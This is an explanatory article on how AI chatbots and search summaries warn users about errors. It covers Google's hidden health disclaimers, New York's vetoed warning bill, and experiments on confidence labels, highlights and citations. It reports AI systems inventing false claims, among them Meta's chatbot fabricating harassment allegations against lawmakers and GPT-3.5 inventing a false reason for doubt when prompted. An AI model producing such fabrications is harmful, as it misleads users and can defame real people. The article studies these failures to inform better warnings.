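People often read Google's AI Overviews before deciding which site to trust. A February 2026 Guardian report by Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no disclaimer on medical summaries as first displayed. Readers had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text, where a notice in a smaller, lighter font recommended consulting a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis and added, "AI responses may include mistakes."

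Google did not deny this, according to the Irish Examiner's version of the report. A spokesperson said the text of the summaries often mentions seeking medical attention "when appropriate", in addition to what the company called a clear disclaimer. By then Google had removed AI Overviews from some medical searches, but not all.

Critics wanted the notice moved. Tom Bishop, of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan, asked for it to be the first thing people see, in the same size of type as the rest. Sonali Sharma, the lead researcher on the disclaimer study, argued that an immediate and seemingly complete answer reassures people, so they are less likely to scroll down to a disclaimer. She also pointed out that a summary can mix correct and incorrect statements that a non-expert can't tell apart. Many more people would see the notice if it were at the top of every medical summary, but it wouldn't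 help them identify the incorrect statements.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) bears on the claim that Google's summaries recommend help when appropriate. The organisation, which reviews technology for families, tested Google's AI features from May to July 2026 on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. It judged that 214 of its mental health prompts clearly called for a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews supplied one for 58% of these prompts, and AI Mode, Google's more conversational search feature, for 77%. The results show how often a message meant to appear "when appropriate" can fail to appear, although they concern the detection of people in crisis rather than of wrong answers.

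In the same tests, AI Overviews presented right and wrong answers with equal confidence. They were correct 85% to 90% of the time on questions with known answers, such as who holds an office. When a question assumed something false, they rejected the assumption only about half the time. Asked for the outcome of a lawsuit against TikTok that was still in progress, they reported a "$400 million settlement". Google usually displayed the line "AI can make mistakes", but it was missing from a summary with a made-up claim about an inquiry into Meta, which the US Federal Trade Commission had not announced.

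Google may already be able to base some conditional warnings on whether repeated answers disagree. When Common Sense Media repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats differed in important ways, including accuracy, depth and perspective. Some of these differences would cause false alarms, because two different accounts of the Crusades can both be sound, but users currently see no sign that the answers vary.

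In October 2026, Schwartz reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that a different label, the heading "AI Overview", had disappeared from some desktop results about films and television shows, though it remained on phones. He suspected a bug, which had caused the same problem before. The heading tells readers that AI wrote the text, and people who don't know that have less reason to look for a notice about AI mistakes.

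### A notice shown only at login

A German university put its chatbot's warning about false information even further from the answers, on the login page but not in the chat. The chatbot had the university's logo and colours but ran on GPT-4o by default, as ChatGPT did at the time. ChatGPT showed its own warning under the box where users type.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students and staff between March and May 2025. Of the 526 respondents, 116 regularly used both chatbots and rated each on scales from 1 to 5.

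| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Made-up or false content noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Caution, such as checking other sources | 4.18 | 4.13 |

People noticed less false content in the university's chatbot than in ChatGPT and trusted it more. But on 50 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 wrong answers and ChatGPT gave 19. That difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the belief that the university's chatbot was more accurate.

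Hannig and colleagues think the logo and the missing notice may have made people less alert, and they recommend putting a warning in the chat. The survey can't separate these two causes from each other or from differences in use, since people used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work and study but also used ChatGPT for private purposes. People reported checking both systems about equally, which counts against the idea that the missing notice made them less careful, but this evidence is also weak because the caution scale was unreliable. Experiments that vary only the disclaimer better show how it affects decisions.

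### New York's attempt to require a notice

New York nearly made a standing notice compulsory, but the governor vetoed the bill, as Campbell (2026) recounts in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez proposed it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations in 2024 against several state lawmakers, including the two of them. They argued that people should know that such systems can be wrong, whichever one they use. ChatGPT already had a notice on the screen, but xAI's Grok had one only in its terms of service.

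The text in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) went through three versions. The first, from January 2025, required a warning designed to "consistently apprise the user" that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* describes what remained when the legislature passed the bill on March 9, 2026:

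| | First version | Version passed |
|---|---|---|
| What the notice had to say | Outputs may be inaccurate and/or inappropriate | Outputs may be inaccurate |
| How to show it | Conspicuously, so as to inform users consistently | Clearly and conspicuously, on the user interface |
| Civil penalty | $25,000 | $1,000 for each user not notified |

The duty would have applied to a system's owner, licensee or operator from 90 days after the bill became law. The bill did not define "clearly and conspicuously". A notice behind Google's "Show more" button would have been hard to defend under that standard. It is less clear whether a notice at login would have met it, especially as the legislature had dropped the requirement to inform users consistently.

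The vote was nearly unanimous, but business groups objected strongly. The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, a memo from a New York employers' association, called consumer transparency a legitimate goal but opposed the bill. Its best argument was that the bill was too broad. It covered generated images, video and audio as well as text, and an invented picture of a dragon can't meaningfully be inaccurate. It also seemed to cover tools that a company's own staff use. The Business Council wanted to require a notice only where there was a reasonable risk of harm from deception about the content's origin or accuracy.

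Another objection was to the penalty. Because each user counted as a separate violation, a service that failed to notify a million users could have faced $1 billion in penalties, even if nobody was harmed. The Business Council asked for penalties based on actual harm, or protection for companies that had tried to comply. That request is reasonable for a small operator that misplaces a notice, but less so for a large company, which could easily display the one fixed sentence that was all the law would have required.

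Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies also warned that the bill might be unconstitutional, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association lobbied the governor. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. She wrote that it took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" to all generative systems "regardless of context". According to Campbell, one of her concerns was that requiring a notice on artistic and expressive content that nobody intends as fact might violate free-speech protections.

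She objected that the bill covered too many kinds of system. That objection doesn't settle whether a notice on a factual chatbot should depend on the answer. A narrower bill could satisfy her and still require the same notice under every medical, legal and historical reply. Vanel said he hoped to compromise with her office in 2027, and that the main thing was to agree that some disclosure is important.

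The bill would also have done little about the incident that inspired it, because the same notice would have appeared beside every true statement about the lawmakers. A grounding check could have shown that no source supported the allegations.

### Other rules, and why conditional warnings are harder to require

Existing disclosure laws mostly show how much easier it is to require a fixed statement. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act makes sellers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal district court upheld the law as constitutional, and the case was on appeal when A3411 passed. The precedent only partly helps supporters of accuracy notices. A seller knows whether it used personal data to set a particular price, so the disclosure tells the customer something about that price, while a standing accuracy notice doesn't tell a user whether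 a particular answer is wrong.

The Business Council recommended Colorado's approach, which requires companies to tell consumers they are interacting with an AI system unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. Whether a company must disclose this depends on context, but the disclosure need not mention accuracy. For medicine, Morton reports that Sharma and colleagues found no consistent, enforceable requirement for disclaimers across jurisdictions as of 2025. Neither A3411 nor the Colorado and New York disclosure rules require a warning that depends on how likely an answer is to be wrong.

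Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the case, the potential for harm and the chance that the user will misunderstand. This is more selective than A3411, and any decision about when to warn should consider the stakes. But the proposal doesn't account for the probability of error. Two replies about equally serious symptoms would get equally strong disclaimers even if the model had very high confidence in one and very low confidence in the other.

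A legislature that wanted conditional warnings would also have to decide how to check them. An inspector can confirm a standing notice by opening the website, but checking a conditional warning takes a full audit, and lawmakers would have to set acceptable error rates for different subjects. Penalties would also need careful design, because if a company paid $1,000 for each missed error and nothing for a false alarm, its cheapest option would be to flag every answer, making the conditional warning a standing notice again.

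## How users interpret warnings and confidence labels

A warning can appear on exactly the answers that need it and still fail because readers misunderstand it. "I'm fairly sure" may reassure one reader and alarm another, and people can take a link as proof without opening it.

### What readers think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. In one illustration, a model gives its answer a 46% chance of being right, but a reader who sees only its explanation puts the chance at 95%. The study defines two gaps:

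- The calibration gap is the difference between how closely readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy and how closely the model's own confidence does. Both use expected calibration error.
- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well readers and the model tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

In the first experiment, 122 people in the US each read 40 answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the models' confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities.

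| Model and type of question | Model's accuracy | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were fairly useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but readers did only slightly better than guessing. Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The size of that overestimate may not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. Someone used to a chatbot that is mostly right would naturally guess too high. Readers who rated their own knowledge of the subject highly were not clearly better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5's answers, their AUROC was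 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others.

In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at spotting errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies. Shortening a long explanation might therefore help readers judge answers as much as adding a hedge would.

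The wording also affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". Participants saw these phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps were narrower in this subset, but readers still had a higher calibration error than the models.

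This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation. Participants never used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so they could not learn how reliable its answers were when it said "not sure". Better estimates also didn't lead participants to better answers of their own, since few knew enough to improve on the model's. Even wording that matches the model's confidence gives little warning of errors that the model repeats on every run.

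### What "85% confident" means to people

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment, all conducted in the US in 2025 with regular AI users.

The researchers first interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. One design put "85%" under a reply. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure like that meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

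| Interpretation of "85% confident" | What a user might conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | About 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Part of this answer is definitely wrong |
| 85% of the answer matches the cited source | The source may be wrong, or the rest may still be true |
| The sources mostly agree | A few sources disagree |
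| The system has already checked the answer | There is no need to check it again |

Only the first interpretation matches what researchers mean by calibrated confidence. The last is the most dangerous, because it leads users to treat a figure that indicates possible error as a reason not to check. One interviewee said of a very confident chatbot, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Interviews with eight young people can show that these interpretations exist, but not how common each one is.

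Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because a number seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague, since nothing explained where they came from. Interviewees also wanted sources. Some used the confidence figure mainly to decide how much research to do themselves.

The survey of 1,000 adults suggests that people don't yet use confidence figures to check answers. About 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Their most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources, while asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom. Still, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday questions.

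In the experiment, 5,151 adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. It showed a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. The answer was right or wrong. It came with one of five indicators or none:

- a label saying high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
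- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful

Across the four indicators that expressed confidence, people who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 on average on a five-point scale, and people who saw low confidence rated it 3.62. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and almost identical to the difference between ratings of right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62). In this setting, the confidence level shown, which the researchers had assigned regardless of accuracy, influenced people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

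Even with a low-confidence indicator, the average rating was well above the midpoint of 3. The formats didn't differ significantly in this comparison, so people who saw "30%" probably didn't conclude that the answer was more likely wrong than right. Developers who expect a low figure to make people reject an answer should test that assumption.

Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment. Trust was slightly higher with a plain confidence label or source icons, but no format differed significantly from showing nothing.

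When participants then learned whether the answer was right, their trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that a wrong answer shown with high confidence damages trust more than a right answer shown with low confidence. The interviews support this. One person, imagining a confident error, said "I'll be very mad". Interviewees generally found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable.

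The experimental evidence that users lose more trust when a wrong answer is stated confidently is weaker than it may look. Trust fell by 0.57 with high confidence and 0.41 with low confidence, but these averages pool right and wrong answers. A separate test found that the effect of the confidence level depended on whether the answer was right (p = 0.02), but this interaction was tiny. High confidence also tended to produce better first impressions, so trust may have fallen further partly because it started higher.

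People rated medical answers lower overall, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. Despite this, the researchers suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions.

The test was limited because participants saw only a single screenshot of one answer, couldn't open a source and had no decision to make. The results describe first impressions, which may be the only impressions some users form. They can't show whether people would learn over weeks which systems' "low confidence" labels deserve attention.

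### The same words from another system or in another language

People seem to interpret a phrase by comparing it with how the system usually talks. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. They saw only the start of each reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. Both agents used the same moderate phrases, but the rest of one agent's phrases were very confident and the rest of the other's were doubtful. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57% when they came from the doubtful one.

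"I'm pretty sure" sounds like a warning from a system that is usually certain, but like reassurance from one that usually hedges. A software update that changes how often a chatbot hedges could therefore affect how users interpret its warnings, even if the wording stays the same. Frequent hedging is also bad for the company, because only 40% of players wanted to work again with the agent that often expressed doubt, compared with 74% for the confident one.

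Translation adds another difficulty. For Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese played a similar game in both of their languages, with 45 people in each group. These are the rates at which they relied on strongly confident phrases, such as "I'm 100% sure it's...":

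| Language | Reliance on confident phrases |
|---|---|
| English | 66% |
| French | 55% |
| German | 62% |
| Japanese | 79% |

The English figure averages all three groups, so the rows don't cover the same people. Comparing each group's responses in its two languages gives better evidence. French speakers treated confident phrases about the same in both languages, German speakers relied on them less in German than in English, and Japanese speakers relied on every kind of phrase more in Japanese, including those expressing doubt.

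This is probably because Japanese speakers often soften statements out of habit, so "I think" is a weaker sign of doubt. GPT-4o followed the same convention. When the researchers prompted it to express how sure it was, 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Measured by the number of hedges, Japanese users get more warnings, but they were also more inclined to ignore them.

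Rathi and colleagues combined the reliance rates with how often GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong. They estimated that people would rely on a wrong answer in about 7 of every 100 confidently worded replies in English and 12 in Japanese. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. But it gives developers good reason to test translated warnings with native speakers rather than assume a faithful translation has the same effect.

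### Comparing the formats

| Format | Example | What users tend to infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "I'm not sure, but..." | The system is more or less certain than usual | The meaning varies with the system and the language |
| Percentage | "85% confident" | Someone has measured something exactly | People disagree about what the number measures |
| Label | "Low confidence" | The answer may need more checking | People may still think the answer is mostly accurate |
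| Highlighted passage | A date marked in orange | This part is doubtful, and perhaps the rest is too | Doubt can spread to sound passages |
| Source link | An icon that opens a web page | The system did research and has proof | A broken or irrelevant link can look just as good |

The best evidence on links and highlights comes from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccines, then rated how accurate, believable, complete, unbiased and trustworthy they were. Adding references and links raised trust by the same amount whether the references were valid or were invented, irrelevant or broken. An interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues offered a plausible explanation, that a link makes it look as if the system "went in and did research".

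Highlighting, by contrast, lowered trust in the answer, both when only low-certainty passages were marked in orange and when high-certainty passages were also marked in green. Trust fell less when green was included. Any colour-coding, even green, may remind people that the system can be wrong. People who saw highlights also spent less time evaluating the results, even though highlighting is meant to encourage checking.

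Li and Aral kept the highlights independent of the information itself, so their experiment can't show whether accurate highlights would lead people to doubt the right passages. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) offers some evidence that they would. The researchers wrote a reply containing several errors and gave its phrases factuality scores by hand. People who had first rated the reply as accurate appropriately lowered their trust after seeing scores that marked the errors. Participants also preferred the design that coloured every phrase. Because the scores were assigned by hand, the study doesn't show whether automatic scores would work as well.

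Highlights can also mark support instead of doubt. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models tag the facts in their answers that came from the question. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers, but also made wrong answers more convincing. A reader who sees that every number in a calculation matches the question may not notice that the calculation is wrong.

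Some doubts involve more than a single phrase. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything questionable in long AI-written texts. The participants marked single words, whole paragraphs and conflicts between sentences. One reader asked why a text dated the first detection of something to 1968 when, according to an earlier sentence, people had observed it in 1054. Highlighting either date alone wouldn't explain the problem, so the warning has to connect the two.

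### Friendly chatbots and tools for checking

The tone of an answer also affects how credible it seems. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant a question and gave all of them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants who got a highly conversational version of the assistant found the false information more credible than those who got a plainer one, apparently because they were less likely to think of the assistant as a machine without human judgment.

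The researchers also varied how people could check the information. One group saw a small icon warning that it might be incorrect, another had to click a button to verify it before continuing, a third could choose whether to click, and a fourth had none of these features. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State, where Sundar works, reports that the icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half of those given the choice did so.

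Some people who chose to click may already have been doubtful, so the button may not have caused all of the difference. Because everything the assistant said was false, lower trust was always the right result. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking a true answer would have restored confidence in it, which a good verification tool should also do.

Other studies also suggest that a friendly tone increases reliance. In the game by Zhou and colleagues, adding "I'm happy to help!" to some replies made the agent seem more competent to players and slightly increased their reliance on it. Yazan (2026) reports that a warm style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong, and that whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, not on the answer. Developers should therefore test a warning inside the chatbot's normal conversation,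 because it may work less well there than on a plain test page.

### Rewriting a vague warning

Consider the wrong answer about labetalol from the experiment by Warren and colleagues. It gave the usual starting dose as 500 mg twice a day, when the correct answer was 100 mg. Suppose a chatbot gives that answer and links to a page that describes the medicine's side effects but lists no doses. A grounding check could supply the details for a better warning:

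| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague | This answer may be inaccurate. Please verify important information. |
| Specific | We could not confirm the starting dose of 500 mg. The linked page describes side effects but gives no doses. Before taking any, compare this number with the leaflet in the packet or ask a pharmacist. |

The specific version includes the doubtful claim, the reason for doubt and a suggested check. It also avoids a percentage that readers could interpret in five ways.

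There is good reason to replace vague warnings. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on AI-written scientific texts in which the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived the text. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany answers about the 2024 European elections. Neither a disclaimer asking them to verify the answer nor a list of sources made them significantly more likely to choose to verify it, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People chose to verify mostly when they already doubted what they had read, so an effective warning probably has to give them a specific reason for doubt.

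Mei and colleagues came closest to testing the whole rewrite with their system, U-Lens. It groups doubtful material into items, ranks them by importance, and gives each an explanation and possible next steps. In a comparison with ordinary confidence cues, 18 people used U-Lens to check long answers under a limited budget. They checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. These results support the combination, but the sample is small and the experiment can't show which part made the difference.

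Considered separately, the parts have uneven support. Naming the claim has some support, since people responded sensibly when hand-made scores marked the actual errors. Suggesting a check has indirect support from the Penn State experiment, where participants found false information less credible after verifying it. But they had a button beside the answer, and finding a leaflet takes more effort.

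The effect of giving a reason for doubt has the least direct evidence. Interviewees wanted to know what a confidence score was based on, but none of these experiments tested a specific reason separately from the rest of a warning. Li and Aral tested a general explanation of how AI search works, which, on average, had no effect on trust.

The reason given in a warning can also be false. When Steyvers and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, it wrote that two carts might be moving in different directions, although the question said they had stuck together. A reader would then look for a problem that doesn't exist. The reason should therefore come from something the system found, such as a page with no dose on it, and not from a model that was told to express doubt.

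## Whether warnings improve users' decisions

A warning that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones. The overall rate at which people follow the AI combines these two effects, so experiments have to measure how often people accept wrong answers and right answers separately. Researchers usually do this by choosing in advance which answers will be wrong, showing warnings to only some participants, and comparing every participant's final answers with the AI's.

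### Words of doubt on medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search assistant, with links to sources. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. One group saw answers that expressed no doubt. For the other two, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

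When the AI expressed no doubt, people agreed with it 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person doubt lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy), which could be due to chance. People without the AI were most accurate, at 74.2%, so even first-person doubt only made up for the harm done by an assistant that was wrong half the time.

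Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were almost as accurate on unflagged answers (73.6%) as on flagged ones (75.7%). Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from general caution. When the AI was wrong and showed no doubt, people in this group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw doubt.

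Warnings helped because people could check the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had used their own web search for 34% of flagged answers and 23% of unflagged ones. Even a randomly placed warning can improve decisions, because a successful check steers people away from wrong answers without turning them against right ones. The drawback for the company is that people who saw first-person doubt were less inclined to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without doubt.

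### Less reliance, but seldom better judgment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested people who couldn't look anything up. They recruited 400 participants for difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and for estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers supplied a mixture of good and bad advice, and compared plain advice with three alternatives:

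- a standing notice after every answer, reminding the user to verify it
- red and pink highlights on words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability
- an argument without its conclusion, which people had to work out themselves

The last of these is not a warning, but it serves the same purpose of making people think before they accept an answer.

The analysis covers cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. On the LSAT questions, people who saw plain advice switched to it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. With highlights, the rates fell to 52% for right advice and 38% for wrong advice. With the conclusion missing, they fell to 58% and 37%. The drops for right advice could be due to chance, but they are large enough to matter if real.

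Only the standing notice improved the balance. With it, people accepted right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time, which raised the ratio between the two rates from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of that ratio without correcting for the number, so this one significant improvement could easily be a chance result. No alternative significantly raised final accuracy on either task. Across all versions, people got 46% of the LSAT questions right after seeing advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or GPT-4o had it.

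More detailed warnings can also increase reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions using links, a search panel and AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and others saw doubtful words shaded red. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with acceptance rising by about six points for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps people took the lightly shaded text around the red words as reliable, though the experiment can't confirm this.

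The diagram had a different unwanted effect. It was meant to encourage checking, but participants checked less when they saw it. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Their accuracy did not change, so checking less did not visibly hurt them here.

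Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standing notice on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed about 15% of diagnoses without the notice and 16% with it. The title overstates this result, because students rejected most of the advice even without the notice, which left little room for it to reduce reliance. Given the margin of error, the notice could have had any effect from halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them. The cases also supported both diagnoses, so the trial couldn't show whether students were right to keep their own.

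### Marks that led people to ask again

Marking the number that was wrong produced the clearest improvement. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the SUV with more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, 90 people used either ordinary web search or a tool based on a language model. On a comparison that the tool tended to get wrong, 93% of those using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the tool. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the tool asked again.

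In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the hard comparison, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours. On the two easy comparisons, all three groups did about equally well.

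The marks worked mainly by prompting people to query again. Among people who had coloured marks and first asked for a direct comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 queried again on the second task, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it was usually wrong. More than 40% of people with coloured marks still chose the wrong car.

In the study by Spatharioti and colleagues, checking was unusually likely to help. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its error when asked again, which could make the user more confident in the wrong answer.

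### What separates the gains from the failures

Each pair of figures in this table gives the rate without a warning, then the rate with one. An asterisk marks a change that the researchers found statistically significant.

| Study | Task | Sample | Warning | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Medical questions | 404 | First-person doubt on half the answers | 67% → 52% | 89% → 91% | 64% → 73%* |
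| Kim and colleagues | Medical questions | 404 | Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% | 64% → 68% |
| Bo and colleagues | LSAT logic | 400 | Standing notice | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% | No significant change |
| Bo and colleagues | LSAT logic | 400 | Highlighted words | 56% → 38%* | 66% → 52% | No significant change |
| Bo and colleagues | Jar estimates | 400 | Standing notice | 61% → 53% | 80% → 74% | No significant change |
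| Bo and colleagues | Jar estimates | 400 | Highlighted words | 61% → 58% | 80% → 80% | No significant change |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Medical questions | 192 | One score per answer | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% | 66% → 62% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Medical questions | 192 | Score per reasoning step | 52% → 52% | 83% → 82% | 66% → 65% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Medical questions | 192 | Shaded words | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% | 66% → 65% |
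| Spatharioti and colleagues | Choosing a car | 120 | Red numbers | 74% → 47%* | Similar on easy tasks | 26% → 53%* (hard task) |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Choosing a car | 120 | Red and green numbers | 74% → 42%* | Similar on easy tasks | 26% → 58%* (hard task) |
| Kıyak and colleagues | Ambiguous diagnoses | 186 | Standing notice | Advice taken: 15% → 16% | No single right answer | Not measurable |

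The acceptance rates for first-person and impersonal doubt are averages over flagged and unflagged answers, calculated from the published figures. In the jar study, people accepted advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it, and advice was right if it was better than their first estimate. In the car study, the wrong answers accepted are wrong choices on the hard task.

Marking specific parts of an answer can help if those parts decide the question. The red cargo figure showed people what to ask about next. The highlights on LSAT advice and the shading on medical answers covered words throughout an explanation, including words that may have been uncertain only because other wordings were possible. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies and also conclude that targeted information looks more promising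 than general warnings. One of their examples is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), in which telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them find errors in three kinds of task.

The marks also have to be on the answers that are wrong. In the car experiment, the tool's wrong figures were usually red by design. For the LSAT questions, the researchers had GPT-4o argue for wrong options as well as right ones, so its token probabilities may have had little to do with whether its advice was good. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the overconfidence common in current uncertainty scores, so their null result is more relevant to real products than a result from perfect marks would be.

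Being able to check an answer seems to matter at least as much, since it explains how randomly placed doubt could help on medical questions. It might also explain why the standing notice helped with LSAT questions, which people could reread, but not with an estimate of 856 jellybeans in a jar, which they could check only against a photograph. But checking can't be the whole explanation, because Villavicencio and colleagues gave people links and a search panel and found no gain. One participant described verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

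None of these experiments varied all three factors separately. They also used different models, tasks and ways of displaying doubt, so comparing them can suggest what makes a warning work but can't show how much each factor contributes.

### Doubt next to a citation

Many chatbots now cite sources, so expressions of doubt will often appear beside a link that makes the answer look well supported. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested this combination in a pilot study. Participants saw trivia answers, half of them wrong, each with a link to a page that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. They opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting page and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

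The effect on acceptance was much smaller. Doubt lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% with an unrelated page and from 63% to 57% with a supportive one. Sohn and colleagues did not report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the doubt improved anyone's score.

The study also had only six participants, and its figures are odd. They imply that when people left the linked page unopened, they accepted nearly every answer if the page was unrelated but only about 62% if it supported the answer, even though they couldn't tell the two apart without opening the link. The increase in source checking is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is too early to expect the same effect in a product.

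Opening a source can help people more than reading an explanation. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This suggests putting a warning beside relevant evidence that the user can inspect.

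### How often people question answers in real conversations

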